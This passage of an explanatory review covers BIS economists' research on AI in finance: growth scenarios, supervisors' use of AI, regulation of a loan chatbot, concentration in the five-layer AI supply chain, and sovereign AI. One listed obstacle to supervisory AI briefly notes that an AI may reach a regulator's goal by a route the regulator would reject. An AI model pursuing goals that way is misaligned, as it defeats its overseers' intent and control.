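The first of these has the most evidence, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Shreeti and her co-authors cite the writing experiment by Noy and Zhang as a sign that the extra pay of highly educated workers is shrinking. Noy and Zhang measured people's writing speed and quality with and without ChatGPT, not their pay. In 2024, Shreeti and her co-authors saw no sign of large-scale disruption in recent data.

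The point about interest rates is less obvious than the others. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is:

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and γ is how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A tenfold rise would ruin anyone who had to refinance a large debt before their income had risen enough to cover the higher interest.

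The tax problem seems easier to avoid. An economy with soaring output has plenty to tax, so a government would run short of revenue mainly if it failed to shift its taxes from wages to profits. That shift may be politically hard, especially if the profits are abroad.

Shreeti and her co-authors attach no probabilities or dates to either scenario. Shreeti added the question "Land in the middle?" to her Vienna slide comparing the two. Gambacorta (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera*, still describes the full range of outcomes, from productivity gains with AI as a "copilot" to stress throughout the financial system.

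### Supervisors and their staff

Regulators have their own uses for AI. It suits the supervision of individual banks, where there is a lot of data and a program can look for signs of trouble or market manipulation. Watching over the financial system as a whole is harder. Aldasoro and colleagues take five obstacles from Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), who thank Shreeti among others for comments on their paper:

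- Crises are rare, so there is little data to learn from.
- Each crisis is different, and the next may start somewhere that nobody was watching.
- People change their behaviour in response to policy. If a program flags banks that lend heavily on property, for example, banks may move the risk elsewhere, and the old warning sign stops working. Economists call this the Lucas critique.
- An aim such as "financial stability" is too vague for a program to pursue reliably.
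- The AI may reach the regulator's goal by a route that the regulator would reject.

Shreeti and her co-authors reply that better AI may ease all of these problems. It could learn from individual transactions, news and simulated crises, find patterns common to different crises, and reason about how people would respond to a policy. Progress in alignment could make its goals easier to specify. The argument about data is convincing up to a point, since a model can learn a lot about how losses spread without observing a full crisis. But a simulation contains only the dangers its designers, human or AI, thought to include. Better reasoning doesn't remove the Lucas critique, because banks will have better AI too and can use it to anticipate the regulator.

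Central banks also need people who can run these systems. *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, a 2025 Bulletin by Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, including Shreeti, considers two possibilities. Copilots would help staff with tasks such as coding and drafting reports. Agents would take over some tasks, such as checking the central bank's own transactions or continuously updating an economic forecast. Both would require new skills, but agents would shift more of the work to supervision. An agent might carry on despite a formatting error in the data that someone using a copilot may notice.

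Bell and colleagues use a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks, almost 90% of which said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, especially in cyber security, IT, data science and AI. Private companies often pay more, and 58% of the central banks faced legal limits on whom they could hire or how. For 47% these included rules on where to find recruits, such as civil service exams, and for 43% citizenship requirements. Bell and colleagues recommend retraining existing staff, offering AI specialists interesting data and public-spirited work, and using contractors mainly for short-term gaps.

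The survey is good evidence that central banks struggle to hire technical staff, but it can't show how much AI contributed, because the five years included the pandemic and, in many countries, an unusually tight labour market. The Bulletin also described agents as experimental and predicted that they would transform central bank work over the next decade. Agents came much sooner to the markets that central banks oversee. By June 2026, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) had urged central banks in *Agents of change* to adapt quickly to the use of agents in trading and payments.

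### What should governments regulate?

Aldasoro and colleagues think governments should intervene when the use of AI creates an externality, meaning harm to people outside the decision, that threatens an aim such as financial stability, competition or consumer protection. A bank with a slow and irritating chatbot loses customers, so it has good reason to fix it. But if many banks rely on similar models, each adds to the risk of a general crash and bears only part of the damage, so the market won't solve the problem.

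For the risks that do need regulation, they summarise existing guidelines in eight principles: social and environmental well-being, transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety and security, human oversight, and reliability. They apply these principles to a system's design, its deployment and its long-term effects on the economy. At each stage, developers and regulators would set good practice, make the system visible to outsiders, measure its risks and create incentives to manage them.

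Their example is a chatbot for loan applications that answers questions, checks applicants' identity and creditworthiness, and emails them personal offers. Under their general measures, during design the bank would document how the chatbot works, limit what it may do and have an outsider audit it, for instance for discrimination. The bank would then introduce it in steps, test whether people can trick it, and share reports of failures. It should also be clear who is liable for mistakes. They mention Air Canada, which had to answer for false information its chatbot gave a customer. In the long run, regulators would track how widely banks use such systems and whether banks could switch suppliers.

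A chatbot could satisfy all eight principles and still add to the danger of herding. If every bank used a similar one, each chatbot might be fair, reliable and well documented, yet the banks might all stop lending to the same businesses in the same week. To catch this, regulators have to examine many systems together. In their later summary, Aldasoro and colleagues suggest doing so with stress tests that vary how much firms use AI, how similar their systems are and how capable those systems are.

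Human oversight is also harder to arrange than the principle implies. A loan officer could review every loan a chatbot refuses, but no one can approve each trade by an agent that makes thousands a minute. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden considered a human check on everything agents do "unlikely to be realistic" and said that the Bank of England had not designed its rules with autonomous agents in mind. People may instead have to set limits in advance and keep the power to stop an agent that reaches those limits.

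Parts of the paper's account of the law are now out of date. It treats a 2023 executive order as the centre of US policy, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It also describes the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. These cover assessing a person's creditworthiness, so they would apply to the loan chatbot. The EU has since postponed them until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

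The authors want common rules and common methods of assessing risk partly because countries differ. Without them, a bank could run a risky system from wherever the rules are weakest, while its losses spread across borders. In Vienna, Shreeti's last slide before questions described global cooperation on AI regulation as "crucial" and listed preventing such regulatory arbitrage among its aims.

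## What has she found about the firms that produce AI?

In *The AI supply chain*, a BIS Paper from March 2025, Shreeti and Leonardo Gambacorta describe AI as five connected markets, or layers, and argue that large technology companies are gaining influence in all of them. Central banks have a reason to ask who makes AI models, since many banks may soon depend on a few similar ones. The *Review of Network Economics* published a journal version of the paper later in 2025, according to EconPapers' *Details about Vatsala Shreeti*.

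### The five layers

The first layer is hardware, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of this market at over 90% in *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (2025), a summary of their paper. Nvidia first made its GPUs for video games and was early to sell them for AI. It bundles them with CUDA, a platform that makes them easier to program. Many developers have written code for CUDA, so a rival with an equally good chip would still have to persuade them to adapt that code.

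The second layer is cloud computing. Few AI developers own enough chips to train a large model, so most rent them in someone else's data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly three-quarters of this market. Data centres are expensive to build, and customers find it hard to switch providers, partly because of egress fees, which are charges for moving data out. Gambacorta and Shreeti note in *Big techs’ AI empire*, a column based on the same paper, that the big techs charge more than the transfer costs them and more than smaller competitors charge. All three companies agreed in 2024 to waive the fee for customers who leave altogether, but this did little for customers who wanted to use two clouds side by side.

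Training data, the third layer, consists of the text, images, sound and video from which models learn. It is less concentrated than the first two layers. But good public data is running short, which favours companies with their own data, such as Google (Gmail and Maps), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn). Gambacorta and Shreeti report that big tech companies have been changing their terms of use so that they can train models on this data.

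The fourth layer is foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. There were over 300 of them by 2025, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta dominated the market. Training one often cost more than $100 million, and users tend to stay with the model they know. Gambacorta and Shreeti still thought newcomers had a better chance here than in chips or cloud computing.

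The last layer is applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants. There are many of them, because a small company can build one on another company's model. But an application that succeeds early may keep most of the users in its niche. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, despite a growing number of competitors.

### How size and reach help a producer

High fixed costs favour large producers in several of these layers. In an invented example, a company trains a model once and then spends $5 a year on computing for each user. The table shows its total cost per user in the first year.

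| Users | If training costs $100 million | If training costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $105 | $15 |
| 10 million | $15 | $6 |
| 100 million | $6 | $5.10 |

If training is expensive and the price is $10, the company with 100 million users makes a healthy profit, while one with 10 million loses money. If training becomes ten times cheaper, both can profit. Gambacorta and Shreeti mention this possibility because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model for much less than OpenAI spent on GPT-4. However, leading developers have tended to spend such savings on training even larger models, which raises the fixed cost again.

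A company can also use its strength in one layer to get ahead in another. Gambacorta and Shreeti call this the "cloud-model-data loop". A cloud provider has the computing power to train good models, which it can add to products that people already use. Those people generate data that helps train the next model. The loop resembles the one Shreeti and her co-authors had described for big tech companies in finance.

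The strength of the loop depends on whether more data keeps making models better, and the two summaries conflict on this. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* allows for diminishing returns in some uses, while *Big techs' AI empire* refers to increasing returns from every additional unit of data. If returns diminish, a rival with a tenth of the data may have a model that is nearly as good, and the loop soon stops mattering.

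Investment also connects the layers. Big tech companies provided 33% of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and nearly 67% of what generative AI firms raised. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, Microsoft's partnership required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition. Their account overstates how tightly the start-ups were bound. Microsoft had already loosened its exclusivity in January 2025, OpenAI later signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, and Anthropic also uses Google's cloud. A start-up with a leading model evidently has some bargaining power.

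### Risks and remedies

Gambacorta and Shreeti worry that dominant firms will raise prices, limit consumers' choice and hold back innovation. Citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, they also argue that a few firms could steer AI towards whatever is most profitable for them, even where another direction would benefit society more. This concern is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe the inventions that a more competitive industry would have produced.

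The risk to operational resilience is that banks sharing a supplier can all lose service at once. Suppose ten banks run separate systems, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. They will almost never all be down together. If they move to a shared supplier that fails on one day in two hundred, each bank has half as many days of outage, but all ten have them at the same time. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud interrupted services at several British banks and many other companies. Gambacorta and Shreeti note that an attack, a change in regulation or a geopolitical conflict could also cut off a supplier.

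Cyber security involves a similar trade-off. A company that holds data for thousands of others is an attractive target, but it can afford better defences than most of its customers. Dependence on a few suppliers also increases the risk of herding, which could harm financial stability.

As remedies, the authors suggest public datasets, data-sharing agreements, investment in open-source models, fair access to cloud computing and lower costs of switching between clouds. Lowering switching costs looks the most practical, because part of the cost is a fee that the cloud provider sets. Data sharing has the same privacy drawback here as in lending. None of the proposals addresses chips, although they are the most concentrated layer by the authors' figures. Open-source models may help a small developer compete with OpenAI, but they will probably still run on Nvidia's GPUs.

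Gambacorta and Shreeti also explain why regulation is difficult. The five layers often fall under different authorities with different aims, countries disagree about how much to regulate, and the technology changes faster than the rules. At a minimum, they want authorities to monitor the markets closely.

### A database of AI firms

Most earlier research on AI producers covered only listed American companies, so Rishabh and Shreeti built a database of 1,246 listed and private firms in 32 economies for *The geography of AI firms* (2026).

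They began with every firm that PitchBook, a commercial database of companies, had tagged as working in AI, big data or cloud services. These included many firms that only use AI, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to sort the firms into producers, users and firms unrelated to AI, based on each company's description, and kept only the producers. They then reviewed the results for each economy by hand, in several rounds, to settle ambiguous cases and add firms that PitchBook's tags had missed.

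GPT-5 Pro also assigned each producer to a main layer and, where appropriate, a second one. It classified one firm at a time, using only a short description and some keywords. Its instructions were to go by what the firm does, even if the text never mentions AI, so that it would not overlook chip factories and data centres. The authors checked a random subset of these answers but report no error rate.

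Some firms fit none of the layers well. Rishabh and Shreeti put Indian IT companies such as Wipro under cloud infrastructure, though they acknowledge that these firms mostly do consulting and systems integration. This choice matters for their finding that infrastructure accounts for more of the value of India's AI firms than any other layer.

Nearly 700 of the firms are in the United States and around 250 in China. The euro area has 59, Israel 42 and the United Kingdom 40. Taiwan, which BIS publications call Chinese Taipei, has only 20, but together they are worth more than twice its GDP. The American firms together are worth about as much as US GDP.

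Most economies specialise. Hardware makes up most of the value in Taiwan, Korea and Japan, and applications do in Canada, Israel and Sweden, among others. The paper places the United Kingdom in both groups, which can't be right. To measure specialisation, the authors use an index:

D = 1 − Σₗ sₗ²

Here sₗ is layer *l*'s share of the total value of an economy's AI firms. The index is 0 if one layer has all the value and 0.8 if the five layers have equal shares. An economy with 80% of the value in hardware and 20% in applications scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration, but they apply it to the shares of individual firms. This index uses only the shares of layers, so an economy could score 0.8 with a monopoly in every layer.

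Economies with more venture capital tend to have more AI firms and a more even spread across the layers. Venture capital plausibly helps, because funds buy stakes in young companies that often lack the collateral or steady income banks require. But investors also go where the promising firms already are. The sample makes the link harder to interpret, because it includes only firms worth more than $500 million, and a private company usually gets a valuation by raising money from investors, so firms that grew without them could be missing.

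The $500 million threshold also excludes most start-ups, which probably affects the picture of applications more than that of chips, where a firm needs to be large to compete. AI teams inside companies that mainly do something else are also hard to capture, as is the work of universities and governments.

Rishabh and Shreeti measure investment deals across borders, and call it a significant home bias when more than 30% of deals are with companies at home. The share was 64% for AI firms in the United States and 74% for those in China. More than half of the firms in the database are American, so even an investor who picked among them at random would make most of its deals in the United States. China has about a fifth of the firms, which makes its 74% much more striking. The study does not measure foreign ownership. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, so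 its value is part of an American company's.

### The twenty giants

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bulletin published two months before the database, used an earlier version of the same research to study the 20 most valuable AI firms at the end of 2025. Thirteen are American, including Nvidia, Apple and the privately held OpenAI and Anthropic. Three are Chinese (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance). The other four make chips or the machines that produce them: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands. The top seven firms were worth more than twice as much as the other 13 combined. The list omits Broadcom, which designs AI chips and was worth well over $1 trillion at the time, and the authors don't say why.

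The table shows the listed giants' share of each economy's total. The totals cover listed companies and mostly exclude financial firms.

| | Market value, end of 2025 | Investment, 2024 | Revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30–40% | 21% | 11% |
| Korea | 30–40% | 26% | 12% |
| Taiwan | 30–40% | no figure | no figure |
| Netherlands | 30–40% | 4% | 4% |
| China | about 10% | 1% | 2% |

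Including all the other listed American AI firms in the database raises the US share of investment only from 21% to 23%, though the two studies may define the total slightly differently. About a dozen companies therefore do nearly all of the investing. All AI-related investment came to about 4.9% of US GDP in 2025, so a change in a few companies' investment plans could affect the whole economy.

Frost and colleagues also studied how the American giants have expanded, using a language model to read the business descriptions in the companies' annual regulatory filings and count the layers in which each sold something. The average rose from about two in the early 2000s to between three and four in 2020–24. The early figure covers fewer companies, because Meta and Tesla were not yet listed, or even founded when the period began. It also includes businesses that had little to do with AI at the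 time, such as Nvidia, which was still selling chips to gamers.

The giants also invest in other layers. In the latest period, the American giants made nearly 70% of deals in AI models, about a third in applications and in infrastructure, 30% in data tools and 15% in hardware. These shares cover only deals made by AI producers, so they exclude the venture capital funds that back many start-ups. They also count a small stake the same as a takeover.

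The methods for both measures come from *Market structure and firm outcomes in artificial intelligence*, another paper by Rishabh and Shreeti. They cited it as an unpublished manuscript in April 2026, and it was not on Shreeti's EconPapers list in early November. The list includes another 2026 Bulletin on the industry, *Circular relationships among AI firms*.

Neither market value nor a share of deals measures market power. Apple's value comes mostly from phones, and Tesla's from cars and investors' hopes. ASML makes up the entire Dutch row in the table, with over 30% of market value but only 4% of revenue, because investors expect its profits to grow. A company that makes many deals may be buying future rivals or paying to catch up with competitors.

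Nvidia's gross margin of over 70% suggests considerable market power, although it doesn't subtract the cost of research, which a chip designer also has to recover. In her work on phones, Shreeti estimated margins from how buyers responded to prices, but she has not yet published anything comparable for AI.

### Is the industry too concentrated?

Frost and colleagues describe the giants as engaged in "fierce competition", which drives AI forward. They also see benefits in operating across several layers. A company that designs its own chips doesn't have to pay Nvidia's margin, and it may pass some of the saving on to customers. Google and Amazon both design their own chips, and they are among the few firms with the money to challenge Nvidia. Expansion of this kind worries Shreeti and her co-authors, but it may also be the best hope for competition in hardware.

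Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, likewise found fierce competition among the leading developers of foundation models, along with economies of scale and scope that may push the market towards concentration. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that foundation models had been a dynamic segment, but its *Artificial Intelligence markets* of that year warns that the risks elsewhere are persistent and likely to grow. It cites the concentration of computing power, data and skills, and partnerships with companies that already lead in chips and cloud services.

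The current competition among AI firms may not last. Frost and colleagues cite research by Beraja and Buera on the life cycle of innovative industries, in which many firms first compete for a market, most then leave, and a few survivors share it. Prices may be low and progress rapid until most firms have left. If AI follows this pattern, today's competition is poor evidence of how competitive the industry will be in ten years.

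Heavy investment in AI may also be wasteful, in which case it would be a sign of rivalry but not of a healthy market. Another BIS Working Paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market. Each firm invests to improve its own chances and ignores how this lowers everyone else's, so together they spend more than the technology is worth to society.

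Concentration among AI producers is also separate from AI's effect on the rest of the economy. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. But sales were more concentrated where a few firms did most of the AI innovation. This is a correlation, and it may arise because large firms have more money for research.

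The case for concern is therefore strongest in chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers have held most of the market and customers find it costly to switch. It is weaker for foundation models. Frost and colleagues cite the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that Chinese models were only months behind. A company whose rivals can catch up in months has little room to overcharge, unless it also controls something those rivals need, such as computing power.

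### Sovereign AI

Governments that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers have begun to build their own AI capacity, often calling it "sovereign AI". Frost and colleagues mention the UK's Compute Roadmap, the EU's AI Factories and Korea's National Sovereign AI Initiative. They see a trade-off between resilience and the waste of paying the same fixed costs several times.

In the invented example from earlier, where training costs $100 million, a national model for 10 million people costs $15 per user, compared with $6 for a model that 100 million people share. The extra $9 is like an insurance premium against losing access. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely that loss is and how good the national model would be.

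The insurance would also be partial, because a country with its own model still needs chips. Even the United States relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Frost and colleagues think a few economies besides the United States and China may be able to produce large firms that operate in every layer. They suggest that smaller economies specialise, for example in applications, adapted models or data about a particular field. A country that specialises still depends on others, but they have a reason to keep supplying it if they need what it makes, as makers of advanced chips need ASML's machines.
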